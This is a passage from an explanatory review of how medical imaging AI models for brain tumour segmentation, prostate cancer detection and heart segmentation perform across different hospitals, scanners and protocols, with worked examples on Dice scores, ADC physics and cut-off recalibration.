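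Some external tests avoid most of these problems. *Robust Glioblastoma Segmentation and Volumetry Without T2-FLAIR* (2026) trained a model on 848 BraTS patients and kept all the University of Pennsylvania patients for testing. The hospital was new to the model, but the test images had been through the same BraTS preparation as the training images. Testing on another edition of BraTS can be weaker still. *FSS-UBrain* (2026) checked for duplicates and found that the 2017–2019 editions overlap with the 2020 edition.

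### Two hospitals with 22 patients each

In *Deep learning for segmentation of brain tumors*, AlBadawy and colleagues (2018) used scans from two American institutions rather than BraTS. The 44 patients had glioblastoma, the most aggressive common glioma, and the researchers trained one network on each institution's scans. The table gives the average Dice score.

| Test patients | Trained at the same institution | Trained at the other institution | Loss |
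|---|---|---|---|
| Institution A | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Institution B | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.17 |

The two networks in each row were tested on the same patients and trained on similar amounts of data, because ten-fold cross-validation left about 20 of the 22 local patients for training. Performance fell for the whole tumour and for each of its parts.

Health Data Management's *Differences in equipment and procedures complicates machine learning* reports that AlBadawy and colleagues suspected differences in imaging were the cause. Most patients at MD Anderson Cancer Center had 1.5T scans with 5 mm slices, while those at Henry Ford Hospital had 3T scans with slices of 3 to 5 mm. With only two institutions, the effects of field strength, slice thickness and other differences between the hospitals are hard to separate. The researchers concluded that finding the cause would take further research.

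Adding the other institution's scans to the training set improved some results but not those for the whole tumour. The networks were also small. *Brain Tumor Diagnosis Using Machine Learning* describes a six-layer design that classified the image patch by patch. Models trained on BraTS now learn from more than 50 times as many patients, so the size of these losses is a poor guide to how those models would perform.

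### Larger tests across hospitals

*Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning*, a systematic review, found that only 15 of 117 studies tested a model on external data. Performance fell by 2.5 to 15 percentage points in these tests, depending on the task and the data.

*Multi-class glioma segmentation on real-world data with missing MRI sequences* reports a much better result. The researchers combined the 1,251 BraTS patients with 480 patients from 12 hospitals and trained three networks from past challenges on 80% of the combined group. The best network, nnU-Net, had a median Dice score of 0.86 on held-out patients from the same sources and 0.93 on 227 patients from other hospitals. Two human experts typically agree with each other at a Dice score of 0.74 to 0.85.

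The outside patients' tumours were probably easier to segment or outlined in a style closer to the network's, which could hide a drop in accuracy caused by scanner differences. The median also hides failures, since it would still be 0.93 if the lowest-scoring quarter of patients all had a Dice of 0. Because the training set included routine scans, the result doesn't show how well a network trained on BraTS alone would have done.

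The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge tested models at far more sites. Hospitals kept their scans, ran the submitted models locally and returned only the results, so the challenge could include patients whose images could not be made public. According to *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, the evaluation covered 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025), in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, report that the models worked well on average and at many institutions, but worse at others. Even the top-ranked model failed on individual patients. They concluded that current models may need adapting to each institution before wide use.

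### Scans from Nigerian hospitals

BraTS-Africa extends the challenge to hospitals with fewer resources. *Brain tumor segmentation in Sub-Saharan Africa patient population* (Adewole, Rudie and colleagues, 2026) describes its 115 glioma patients. DQBM's *BraTS-Africa Advances Inclusive Medical AI* (2026) reports that they came from seven imaging centres in Nigeria. Their scans typically have less contrast and detail than those in the main collection. But *Advancing Precision*, a review of the BraTS datasets, also lists late-stage disease and unusual glioma characteristics among the differences, so these tumours may be harder to segment on any scanner.

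Amod and colleagues trained the same type of network on different combinations of BraTS and African scans. They tested each version on 15 African patients using lesion-wise Dice, which scores each separate piece of tumour and counts missed or false pieces as 0.

| Training scans | Whole tumour | Tumour core | Enhancing tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 African | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 1,251 BraTS | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
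| 1,251 BraTS, then 60 African | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

(The 0.76 follows from the reported average of the three regions.)

Fine-tuning the BraTS network (training it further on local scans) raised its whole-tumour score by 0.16. Without fine-tuning, it outlined oedema poorly. Mixing the 60 African scans with the BraTS scans gave a score of only 0.77, probably because the African scans made up less than 5% of the combined set.

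Scores for the other two regions fell after fine-tuning, but one patient accounts for much of the drop. Without that patient, the drop shrinks from 0.03 to 0.02 for the tumour core and from 0.07 to 0.03 for the enhancing tumour. The gain for the whole tumour remains.

The 0.16 difference does not measure the effect of unfamiliar scanners alone, because the same BraTS network scored only 0.80 for the whole tumour on 219 patients from the main BraTS collection. On the African scans, its whole-tumour score was 0.05 lower, its enhancing-tumour score was 0.05 higher, and its average was almost the same. *OMT and tensor SVD–based deep learning model* reports that the 2023 challenge winner reached 0.91 for the whole tumour on the main collection, so Amod and colleagues' network had plenty of room to improve even there.

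Fine-tuning also gave the network more training and replaced one trained version with five. A fairer comparison would give a control network the same extra training on 60 more BraTS patients. Amod and colleagues did not run this comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the local scans.

Other results are mixed. *Brain Tumor Segmentation in Sub-Sahara Africa with Advanced Transformer and ConvNet Methods* (2025) found that models trained or fine-tuned on African scans consistently beat those that relied on mixed or outside data. But Amod and colleagues cite an earlier combination of three networks, developed for the 2022 challenge, that scored 0.97 for the whole tumour, 0.96 for the core and 0.90 for the enhancing tumour on a small African test set. It scored lower on an outside set that resembled its training data, which suggests that the African cases were relatively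 easy to segment.

Adewole and colleagues report that the six best entries in 2024 had Dice scores 9.4% higher than those in 2023. The teams and their methods changed between the two years, so the improvement cannot be credited to local data alone.

### Causes other than the scanner

**Tumour type.** Kirscher, Metzger and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing nnU-Net Generalization across Brain Tumor Populations in BraTS-GoAT 2026*, trained nnU-Net on 1,351 cases and tested it on a mixture of patient populations. The final model had Dice scores of 0.78 for the enhancing tumour, 0.83 for the core and 0.89 for the whole tumour. A single trained version averaged 0.906 across the three regions on held-out cases from the training collection and 0.831 on the mixture. Tumours and scanners can both differ between populations, so the pooled drop of 0.075 does not show how much each contributed.

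In *Deep learning segmentation of paediatric brain tumours using diffusion-weighted MRI*, the share of outright failures, with a Dice of 0, ranged from 2.8% to 20.4% across models. Seven patients were among the worst cases for at least nine of the 16 models. The team saw no pattern in these patients' scanners, field strengths, ages or sex, but all except one had a tumour type with few training examples. This may point to scarce training data rather than scanner differences, but seven patients are too few to rule out a scanner effect, and the models did not have the same trouble with some other rare tumours.

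Surgery to remove a brain tumour leaves a cavity, and scar tissue at its edge can brighten with gadolinium as a tumour does. The 2024 BraTS glioma data come from treated patients and label the cavity separately. *FSS-UBrain* left these scans out of its comparison because merging the cavity with the enhancing tumour would have changed what the score measured. *Artificial intelligence-based volumetric measurements for longitudinal clinical assessment of treatment response* (2026) found only moderate agreement between AI measurements and a hospital tumour board's judgement in treated patients, and also reported difficulties with FLAIR images.

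Developers can include patients who have had surgery in training. *Repurposing the Public BraTS Dataset for Postoperative Brain Tumour Treatment Response Monitoring* describes HD-GLIO, a segmentation program trained on 455 examinations from before or after surgery. HD-GLIO leaves the surgical cavity out of its outlines.

**Differing outlines.** *CFB-GBM v2.0* (2026) reports how well a network outlined the gross tumour volume, the visible tumour that radiotherapy targets. When trained only on BraTS, the network scored 0.61 against the local experts' outlines, and fine-tuning on those outlines raised the score to 0.80. Fine-tuning let the network learn both the look of the local images and the local rules for outlining a tumour. A difference in rules alone can lower the score substantially. If a network correctly outlines 40 mL under the BraTS rules, but local experts include only 25 mL of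 that tissue, its Dice score is 2 × 25 / (40 + 25) = 0.77, even on a perfect image.

Outlines of oedema are especially vulnerable because its edge is often gradual. *Automated deep learning–based segmentation and volumetric analysis of meningiomas*, a study of tumours in the brain's lining, reported a Dice score for the tumour of 0.87 in cross-validation and 0.86 on outside patients. For oedema, the score fell from 0.63 to 0.31. A different FLAIR contrast could explain the drop, but so could experts drawing the edge in a different place or patients having less oedema.

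A hospital can test whether image preparation causes segmentation errors by running the same model on the same scans with and without manual correction of the skull removal and alignment. The choice of sequences also matters. Canisius, Buchner and colleagues (2026) found that leaving out either the gadolinium scan or FLAIR caused large errors in volume.

After allowing for these causes, there is only weak evidence that field strength itself does much harm. According to the systematic review, models trained on BraTS fail on private 1.5T scanners unless someone first harmonises the brightness values. Since BraTS contains 1.5T scans, the scan protocol or image preparation is a more likely cause than field strength. *Brain tumour segmentation with incomplete imaging data* reports good performance across field strengths, on scans with thick slices, and even on recurrent tumours after surgery.

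### Why a good average can hide missed lesions

The ordinary Dice score is calculated from voxel counts, so large tumours dominate it. If a patient has a 30 mL tumour and a separate 0.5 mL lesion, a model that outlines the large one perfectly and misses the small one scores 2 × 30 / (30 + 30.5) = 0.99. If 20 of 100 patients had such a miss and the model was perfect on the rest, the misses would lower the average score by less than 0.002.

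A lesion of 0.5 mL is about 10 mm across and appears in only two or three 5 mm slices, so a model is more likely to miss it on thick-slice scans. Doctors may care a great deal about a lesion this small, because a new one can mean that the tumour has spread.

Lesion-wise Dice would give this patient 0.5. It would also give 0.5 to a perfect outline with one tiny false spot elsewhere. One of Amod and colleagues' patients had very little oedema, and the whole-tumour scores from their four networks ranged from almost 0 to 0.89, although the outlines of the core were good. Scattered patches of false oedema probably caused the low scores. Lesion-wise scores therefore can't be compared directly with ordinary Dice scores, such as the 0.89 that Kirscher and colleagues report for the whole tumour.

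Averaging over patients also hides failures. An average of 0.85 could mean that every patient scored 0.85, or that one in ten scored 0 and the rest 0.94. When Amod and colleagues tested their BraTS network on African scans, six of the 15 patients (40%) had a whole-tumour score below 0.5. For the average to reach 0.75, the other nine must have averaged at least 0.91.

Dice is also a poor measure of how a model handles patients who have nothing to outline. *Automatic and standardized reporting of perioperative MRIs* reports an average Dice of 0.89 for 3,700 glioma scans taken before surgery. The model detected an enhancing tumour in 99.4% of the patients who had one, but correctly left the image unmarked in only about half of those who didn't. The second figure is very uncertain, because the reported precision of 99.86% implies only about five false alarms in total. A hospital that scans many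 patients without an enhancing tumour could see far more false alarms, and the model's average Dice would not reveal that risk.

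## Diffusion measurements and prostate cancer detection

Models that detect prostate cancer usually analyse a T2-weighted scan, a diffusion-weighted scan with a high b-value and a map of the apparent diffusion coefficient (ADC). Closely packed tumour cells restrict the movement of water, so cancer tends to look dark on the ADC map. Unlike ordinary MRI brightness, ADC has a physical unit, so a model could learn that values below a certain threshold suggest cancer. That threshold works at a new hospital only if the scanner there produces the same ADC value for the same tissue.

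### How b-values change the ADC

Software calculates the ADC at each point from the signals S1 and S2 at two b-values, b1 and b2:

ADC = ln(S1/S2) / (b2 − b1)

Proton density, T2 weighting and receiver coil sensitivity affect the signals at both b-values equally, so they cancel in the ADC calculation. With more than two b-values, software fits a straight line to the logarithm of the signal and calculates the ADC from the slope.

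In real tissue, that logarithm doesn't follow a straight line. It flattens as b rises, because cell membranes and other obstacles hold back some of the water. Malyarenko, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Scanner Harmonization of AI/DL Accelerated Quantitative Bi-Parametric Prostate MRI*, describe the curve with this equation:

ln(S_b/S_0) = −b·D + K·(b·D)²/6

S_b is the signal at a given b-value and S_0 the signal without diffusion weighting. D is the diffusion coefficient that the curve starts from, and K, the kurtosis, measures how strongly it bends. Take a tissue with D = 1.2 × 10⁻³ mm²/s and K = 1:

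- With b-values of 0 and 800 s/mm², ln(S1/S2) is 0.960 − 0.154 = 0.806, so the ADC is 1.01 × 10⁻³ mm²/s.
- With b-values of 0 and 1,400 s/mm², ln(S1/S2) is 1.680 − 0.470 = 1.210, so the ADC is 0.86 × 10⁻³ mm²/s.

The ADC is 14% lower in the second case, although the tissue is the same. In units of 10⁻⁶ mm²/s, which radiologists often use, the two values are 1,008 and 864.

Putting the curve into the ADC formula gives a general rule for two b-values:

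ADC = D − K·D²·(b1 + b2)/6

For this tissue, every 100 s/mm² added to either b-value lowers the ADC by 24 units. (The rule fails at very high b-values, because the equation has the signal rising again above b = 3/(K·D), here 2,500 s/mm².)

Hospitals choose different b-values. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* (Fransen, Bosma and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings for 1,612 prostate scans from three hospitals. At the university hospital in Groningen, the most common set was 50, 500 and 1,000 s/mm². The Martini hospital in the Netherlands and the university hospital in Trondheim, Norway, mostly used 0, 50, 400 and 800. If software used only the lowest and highest values in each set, it would calculate an ADC for the example tissue of 948 in Groningen and 1,008 at the other two hospitals.

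Malyarenko and colleagues measured the effect with a phantom (a test object with known properties) made from gels that mimic prostate tissue. When they calculated the ADC from four b-values, it was 370 units too low. When they used only the images at b = 100 and b = 800, it was 190 units too low, so the choice of images alone changed the result by 180 units.

### Noise, coils and temperature

Scanners save only the magnitude of the signal, so noise keeps the recorded value above zero even as the true signal fades. Suppose normal tissue has a true ADC of 2,000 units, a single-exponential decay and a signal 20 times the noise level at b = 0. At b = 1,400, its true signal is 1.2 times the noise level, but the average recorded value is about 1.7 times, which lowers the measured ADC to about 1,770. A tumour with a true ADC of 700 keeps much more of its signal, so its measured ADC is about 695.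 Noise therefore narrows the ADC gap between normal tissue and cancer, and averaging the saved images does not correct this.

The ADC error from uneven gradients should be small in the prostate if staff centre the scan there, but it can be larger in lymph nodes or bones farther away.

Some hospitals place a receiver coil in the rectum, directly behind the prostate. This endorectal coil picks up more signal than coils on the skin, but it makes nearby tissue far brighter than the front of the gland. The uneven brightness cancels out when the ADC is calculated, but the stronger signal can still raise the ADC of normal tissue by reducing the noise error described above. The coil also presses on the prostate and changes its shape, and air around it can distort diffusion images. Rectal gas can cause the same distortion without a coil, and Malyarenko and colleagues found that their Siemens diffusion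 protocol was more prone to it than their Philips one.

Water moves faster when it is warmer. Hwang, Yung and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization of temperature effects for quality assurance*, use a standard equation for pure water:

ADC of water = exp(8.09 − 2.17 × 1000/T)

T is the temperature in kelvin, and the result is in units of 10⁻³ mm²/s. Near 20°C, one extra degree raises the ADC by about 2.5%. This matters little for patients, whose bodies are all close to 37°C, but a great deal for phantoms, because two scanners would appear to measure ADC differently if their rooms were a few degrees apart.

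### One phantom or patient on several scanners

Hwang and colleagues scanned a phantom on eight scanners at four sites of one American cancer centre. The phantom contained 13 vials with different amounts of a polymer that slows the movement of water. Four of the scanners were 1.5T and four were 3T, all made by Siemens, and all used b-values of 50 and 800. The table gives the results for one vial of each listed concentration. The last two columns show the coefficient of variation across scanners and protocols, before and after the team corrected for the phantom's temperature.

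| Polymer in vial | ADC at 1.5T | ADC at 3T | Variation before | Variation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,120 | 2,056 | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 1,260 | 1,238 | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 905 | 885 | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| 40% | 594 | 574 | 5.0% | 3.0% |

The ADC is slightly higher at 1.5T in all four rows, but it was lower at 1.5T in a second vial with 30% polymer (886, compared with 905 at 3T), so field strength had no consistent effect. Across all the vials with up to 40% polymer, the largest variation fell from 5.0% to 3.4%. At an ADC of 580, typical of an aggressive tumour, 3.4% is only about 20 units.

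These results are close to a best case. The team tested scanners from only one manufacturer, although the centre has more than 30 scanners from two manufacturers and patients often move between them during treatment. The team also imaged the phantom with the coil in the scanner table, even when using the settings for endorectal examinations, so the results don't include any effect of the endorectal coil itself.

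Malyarenko and colleagues ran phantom tests on a 3T Siemens Vida and a 3T Philips Ingenia, using deep-learning reconstruction on both to make the scans six times faster. The ADC error was similar on the two scanners and depended on the b-values, not on the reconstruction, which mainly affected the noise. In brain volumetry, Hu and colleagues did find larger hippocampal volumes after deep-learning reconstruction, but a phantom with large uniform layers has few fine edges for a network to change.

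In *Robustness of apparent diffusion coefficient–based lymph node classification* (Noto, Eveslage and colleagues, 2023), 13 men with recurrent prostate cancer were scanned on both a Philips and a Siemens 3T machine, with the same four b-values. One reader measured 86 lymph nodes on each machine. The average difference between the scanners was only 2 units, but the differences for individual nodes were much larger, with 95% expected to fall within about 350 units in either direction.

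The two scanners agreed almost perfectly on a phantom, so Noto and colleagues attribute much of the scatter to the difficulty of repeating a measurement in a patient. The nodes were typically 6 mm across and the slices 5 mm thick, so a small shift in position could add surrounding fat to the measurement of a node. Without repeat scans on the same machine, nobody can tell exactly how much of the scatter the scanners caused.

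The team then simulated how scanner and reader differences would affect diagnosis. The AUC for identifying nodes with cancer fell only from 0.97 to 0.95, with cancer defined by a PET scan (which uses a radioactive tracer) rather than a tissue sample. But the average ADC of nodes with cancer was 690 units lower than that of other nodes (770 versus 1,460). Lesions within the prostate are much closer together in ADC, so the same scatter would affect their diagnosis more.

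### Normal tissue and cancer on two scanner models

In *Impact of measurement method on interobserver variability of apparent diffusion coefficient*, Takahashi, Yoshida and colleagues (2022) studied 466 patients with 613 lesions that doctors later biopsied. They compared the two most common scanner models, one from GE and one from Siemens. The peripheral zone is the outer part of the prostate, where most cancers start. Pathologists assign prostate cancer a grade group from 1 to 5, and "significant" cancer usually means grade group 2 or higher.

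| Tissue | GE Discovery MR750w | Siemens Skyra | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peripheral zone | 1,322 | 1,599 | +21% |
| Significant cancer | 624 | 667 | +7% |
| Other lesions | 787 | 882 | +12% |

The 21% difference is far larger than the variation in Hwang and colleagues' phantom. The difference for significant cancers was not statistically significant. However, each scanner imaged different men, 275 on the GE model and 144 on the Siemens, so differences in age or in how many had inflammation could have contributed. The peripheral-zone figure is also the median of the whole zone, including any lesions, so it only approximates normal tissue.

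The b-values probably don't explain the difference. Of the 40 patients whose settings the paper lists, most had b-values of 100 and 800, and a few had a lowest value of 50 or an extra image at 400. In the example tissue, changing the lowest value from 100 to 50 would raise the ADC by only 12 units. An error in gradient strength doesn't fit well either, because it would change all three rows by the same percentage.

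Men scanned with an endorectal coil had an average peripheral-zone ADC of 1,484, compared with 1,353 for men scanned without one. The coil could have caused this difference, but so could the mix of scanners. If 57% of the men with a coil and 10% of the others were scanned on the Siemens scanner, the scanner difference in the table would produce a gap of this size on its own.

How a person measures the ADC can affect the result as much as the scanner does. Ten radiologists each measured the same 40 lesions on the same images. When they chose their own measuring area, 95% of their values fell within about 205 units of the group's average. Telling them to cover the darkest part of the lesion with a nine-pixel area reduced this margin to 120 units. One radiologist, who drew much larger areas than the others, averaged 300 units above a computer's measurement. An AI model that reads the whole map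 avoids this source of variation, but a published ADC cut-off still depends on how the radiologists chose the measuring area.

### PI-CAI and its scanners

The largest public test of prostate cancer detection is PI-CAI (Prostate Imaging: Cancer AI), a challenge in which teams submit models for evaluation on hidden cases. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)* (Saha, Bjartell and Huisman, 2024) reports that the challenge used 10,207 examinations of 9,129 men. The training and tuning set had 9,207 examinations from three Dutch centres, and the test set had 1,000 from four centres in the Netherlands and Norway. Only one test centre was new to the models. The organisers publicly released 1,500 of the training examinations.

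All the PI-CAI scans came from Siemens or Philips machines with surface coils, so the collection has no scans from GE machines or with endorectal coils. Diagnostic Imaging (2024) reports that more than 93% of the examinations came from one manufacturer. A good average score on PI-CAI therefore mostly reflects performance on that manufacturer's scans.

The organisers warn that ADC values in the collection are not comparable between centres because protocols differed and the files were scaled inconsistently. In *Public Training and Development Dataset*, Joeran Bosma (2022) announced a correction to the first public release, in which a scaling error had made brightness values in some Philips scans about 2 or 2,000 times too small. A model trained on the uncorrected files could have recognised those scans from their brightness alone.

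The organisers also aligned the three types of image in the 1,000 test cases, 85 of them by hand, so that misalignment wouldn't affect the scores. A hospital that doesn't check alignment could get worse results from the same model.

*Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* (Grobholz, Burn and Prause, 2025) reports that the combined AI system had an AUC of 0.91 on 400 of the test cases, compared with 0.86 for a panel of 62 radiologists. At the same specificity as the radiologists (57.7%), the AI found 6.8% more of the significant cancers. But The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI* notes that the study did not show the AI to be as good as the original hospital readings, for which doctors had the patient's history and could consult colleagues.

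Setting the AI's cut-off to match the radiologists' specificity is a fair way to compare them. But the comparison gives little indication of how the AI would perform at a new hospital, which has to choose a cut-off before it knows the results.

### Detection at other hospitals

Giganti, Moreira da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, tested a commercial program called Pi at six British hospitals. Pi scores each man from 1 to 5 and flags anyone at or above a preset cut-off of 3.5. The six scanners came from two manufacturers and included 1.5T and 3T models. Each hospital supplied scans from 42 men. All but site 4 had also supplied earlier scans for training, and site 4's scanner model was new to the program.

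| Site | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 4 (new) | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| All | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

The program did well at the new site, but its specificity was by far the lowest at site 6, even though it had trained on scans from that hospital. Judging by the published percentages, it flagged about 24 of the 31 men there who did not have significant cancer.

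Giganti and colleagues conclude that the program works regardless of scanner age and field strength. The study offers some support for this, but each hospital used a single scanner, so differences between scanners are mixed with differences between patients. With only 42 men per site, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC at site 6 runs from 0.74 to 0.98. The team also excluded poor-quality scans and any made with a scanner or protocol other than the hospital's preferred one, which removed some of the variation found in routine use.

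The reference standard is another weakness. Of the 252 men, 115 had no biopsy and were assumed to have no significant cancer because their original MRI reports were negative. If the program found a cancer that the radiologist had missed, the finding would usually count as a false alarm. Lucida Medical, which makes the program, funded the study.

Fransen and colleagues tested a model trained on 7,756 examinations, all from Siemens scanners at one Dutch hospital. They wanted to know whether AI could report some scans without a radiologist, so they calculated AUC only for cases in which the model was fairly certain. They chose these cases in two ways, by how closely 15 versions of the model agreed and by how far the versions' average score was from 0.5. The table gives results for both, but the radiologists' figures cover all cases.

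| Hospital | Scanners | AUC, by agreement | AUC, by average score | Radiologists' sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groningen | 84% Siemens, 79% 3T | 0.72 | 0.72 | 83% / 58% |
| Martini | All Philips, 93% 3T | 0.78 | 0.68 | 86% / 54% |
| Trondheim | All Siemens, all 3T | 0.95 | 0.91 | 95% / 78% |

The model did best in Trondheim, where all the scanners were Siemens, as in the training data. But Groningen also used mostly Siemens scanners, and when the model selected cases by agreement, it did no better there than on Philips scans. The b-values don't explain the pattern, because Martini and Trondheim mostly used the same set. Radiologists also did best in Trondheim, so the cancers there may have been easier to recognise, or the images may have been better.

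*Interpretable Prostate Cancer Detection using a Small Cohort of MRI Images* (2026) reports that its models performed near chance on 142 image slices from 19 patients in Prostate158, a public set of 3T scans. One neural network labelled almost every slice as cancer, with a sensitivity of 0.985 and a specificity of 0.053. A simpler classifier found no cancers. Either the small training set or different labelling rules could explain much of this, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of scanners.

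Grobholz and colleagues describe a model that transferred far better. MRI-PTPCa, developed with scans from seven Chinese centres, had an AUC of 0.978 for significant cancer at those centres and 0.972 on the 1,500 public PI-CAI cases. They nevertheless call performance in routine use "fragile across centers, vendors, and protocols".

Outlining the whole prostate seems to be less sensitive to the scanner than finding cancer in it. In *Quantifying Generalizability of Automated Prostate Segmentation*, Chen, Venkataraman and colleagues trained a network on T2-weighted scans from GE and Siemens 3T machines. Its median Dice scores stayed between 0.87 and 0.94 across manufacturers and field strengths. However, the PI-CAI part of the test had no expert outlines, so the network's outlines were compared with another program's. Results also varied more for some scanner models than for others, even from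 the same manufacturer.

### When the cut-off fails but the ranking holds

A hospital can get poor results from a model that still ranks its patients well. Suppose a model's scores follow normal distributions with the same spread in men with and without cancer, and its AUC is 0.91. A cut-off with 95% sensitivity then has 60% specificity. The table shows what happens if a new scanner shifts every man's score by one standard deviation and the cut-off stays the same.

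| Scores on the new scanner | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.91 | 95% | 60% |
| One standard deviation higher | 0.91 | 99.6% | 23% |
| One standard deviation lower | 0.91 | 74% | 89% |

The second row closely resembles site 6 in the study by Giganti and colleagues. The confidence interval for specificity was 9–37% at site 6 and started at 54% or higher at every other site, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A shift in the scores is a plausible cause, but a different mix of healthy men could also have lowered the specificity.

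Specificity is especially vulnerable to scanners that shift the scores, because doctors set the cut-off low to miss few cancers, and many healthy men score near it. In the British data as a whole, lowering the cut-off from 3.5 to 3 reduced specificity from 67% to 49% and left sensitivity at 95%. A scanner that raised every score by half a point would have the same effect if the cut-off stayed at 3.5.

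A cut-off can give unstable results even without a change of hospital. *A multi-architecture study of specificity refinement and false-positive mechanism analysis* (2026) tested models on 300 PI-CAI examinations with a cut-off calibrated on the same collection. The AUC was 0.864 ± 0.047, while specificity was 0.469 ± 0.181. Adding a step to filter out false alarms raised specificity to 0.549 ± 0.132 without lowering sensitivity, but its spread remained large.

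Some failures come from how a model ranks patients, not from its threshold. At site 3 in the British study, the AUC was the lowest of the six sites and the program missed 18% of the cancers, while specificity was normal. Lowering the threshold there would find more cancers but also produce more false alarms. Changing the threshold cannot fix a model whose ranking is close to random, as in the near-chance results on Prostate158 and the AUC of 0.505 for Guo and colleagues' Siemens-trained prostate network on other makes of scanner.

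A hospital with several scanners can mistake a shift in scores between scanners for a drop in the model's ability to distinguish cancer. If half the men in the worked example were scanned on the old machine and half on the one that gives higher scores, the AUC for the whole group would fall to 0.88, although it is 0.91 on each machine. Calculating the AUC separately for each scanner would show that it had not fallen on either.

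### Fixed b-values, corrected ADC maps and local cut-offs

Using the same b-values everywhere removes one known cause of differences in ADC. It may be enough to make two scanners agree on average, as they did in the 13 men scanned by Noto and colleagues. In the phantom and lymph-node results, ADC still varied somewhat with fixed b-values, because of the scanner or because the measurement is hard to repeat.

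Hospitals often standardise the high b-value image by calculating it from images at lower b-values. In Fransen and colleagues' data, almost all the high b-value images were calculated for b = 1,400. This calculation usually assumes a straight-line decay. For the example tissue, calculating from b-values of 0 and 800 gives a signal at b = 1,400 of 24% of the starting value, while a direct measurement would give 30%. Two images labelled "b = 1,400" can therefore differ in brightness by almost a fifth.

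Another option is to correct the ADC map afterwards. Malyarenko and colleagues subtracted the error measured in the phantom from the ADC of patients' lesions, which brought results from different b-values and scanners closer together. But only four of their six patients had visible lesions, all low-grade, and each patient was apparently scanned on only one of the two machines. The study therefore could not test whether the correction made the same lesion's ADC match on both scanners.

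Dividing a lesion's ADC by that of normal tissue in the same man can correct for scanner differences without a phantom. The correction is exact if the scanner multiplies every ADC by the same factor. The averages from Takahashi and colleagues allow a rough test of that assumption.

| Measurement | Significant cancer, GE / Siemens | Other lesions, GE / Siemens |
|---|---|---|
| ADC | 624 / 667 | 787 / 882 |
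| ADC divided by peripheral-zone ADC | 0.47 / 0.42 | 0.60 / 0.55 |

Division reduces the difference between scanners for other lesions from 12% to 7%, but increases it for significant cancers from 7% to 12%, in the opposite direction. A cut-off shared by both scanners has to fall between the higher of the two cancer averages and the lower of the two averages for other lesions. That gap is 18% before division and 17% afterwards, so division does not help here. The test is crude because it uses group averages from different men. None of these studies ran a detection model on the same scans before and after correcting the ADC maps, so the effect on cancer detection is unknown.

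Recalibration uses local cases to adjust the cut-off, or the conversion of scores into probabilities, without changing the images. Giganti and colleagues suggest separate cut-offs for sites 3 and 6 but did not test them on new patients. Fransen and colleagues found that the best limit for accepting the AI's answer without a radiologist differed by hospital. On the measure of disagreement between model versions, the best limit was 0.094 in Groningen, 0.087 at Martini and 0.037 in Trondheim. They chose each limit using the same cases they used to calculate the AUC, which tends to make the results look better than they would be on new cases.

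According to Grobholz and colleagues, a later PI-CAI study recalibrated the AI on 420 examinations, then had 61 doctors read a separate set of 360 with and without its help. The doctors' AUC was 0.882 without the AI and 0.916 with it. The recalibrated AI was therefore useful, but measuring the benefit of recalibration itself would require a comparison with the original version.

Recalibration also needs more local cases than a small hospital may have. The published figures for site 6 imply that 11 of its 42 men had significant cancer. If a new cut-off caught all 11, the true sensitivity could still be as low as 76% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). To be similarly confident that sensitivity was at least 95%, a hospital would need to test the cut-off on about 60 men with cancer and miss none. At the 31% cancer rate in the British study, it would need roughly 190 men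 in total, all with a reliable diagnosis. If each scanner needed its own cut-off, a network with 30 scanners would need about 5,800 men.

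## Heart segmentation from UK Biobank to clinical patients

UK Biobank, a health study of more than half a million British volunteers, provides a very large and uniform set of scans for training heart segmentation models. Testing these models on scans from hospital patients shows how well they perform after training on only one kind of image.

The models usually work on short-axis cine images, a stack of slices across the heart from its base, near the valves, to its tip. They outline the left ventricle (which pumps blood to the body), the muscle around it, and the right ventricle (which pumps blood to the lungs). They do this at end-diastole, when the ventricles are fullest, and at end-systole, when they are emptiest.

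### One scanner model and mostly healthy hearts

Bai, Sinclair and colleagues (2018), in *Automated cardiovascular magnetic resonance image analysis with fully convolutional networks*, trained an early network of this kind. They note that UK Biobank used one protocol and one scanner model, and that most volunteers were healthy and middle-aged or older. Using a single protocol and scanner model keeps measurements consistent within the study, but the team warned that the network might not work well on scans from other manufacturers or sequences.

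Chen, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Generalizability of Convolutional Neural Network-Based Segmentation on CMR Images*, trained a newer network on 3,975 UK Biobank volunteers. All had 1.5T scans from a Siemens Aera, with 1.8 mm pixels and 8 mm slices. The team then tested it, without further training, on two clinical collections:

- **ACDC** has 100 people from one French hospital, 67 scanned at 1.5T and 33 at 3T, all on Siemens machines. It has 20 people without heart disease and 20 with each of four conditions: an enlarged left ventricle (dilated cardiomyopathy), thickened muscle (hypertrophic cardiomyopathy), damage from a heart attack, and an abnormal right ventricle.
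- **BSCMR-AS** has 599 patients from six British hospitals who were waiting for surgery on a severely narrowed aortic valve. Their scans came from nine Siemens and Philips models, and 82 of them were at 3T.

Pixels in the clinical scans were 0.78 to 2.3 mm wide and slices were 5 to 10 mm thick. Staff also plan the stack by hand for each patient, so its angle and the position of the top slice vary. Even these collections cover only part of the range in use. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gathered heart scans from four manufacturers at field strengths from 0.55T to 5T for *Enabling Ultra-Fast Cardiovascular Imaging Across Heterogeneous Clinical Environments*.

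### Heart size in pixels

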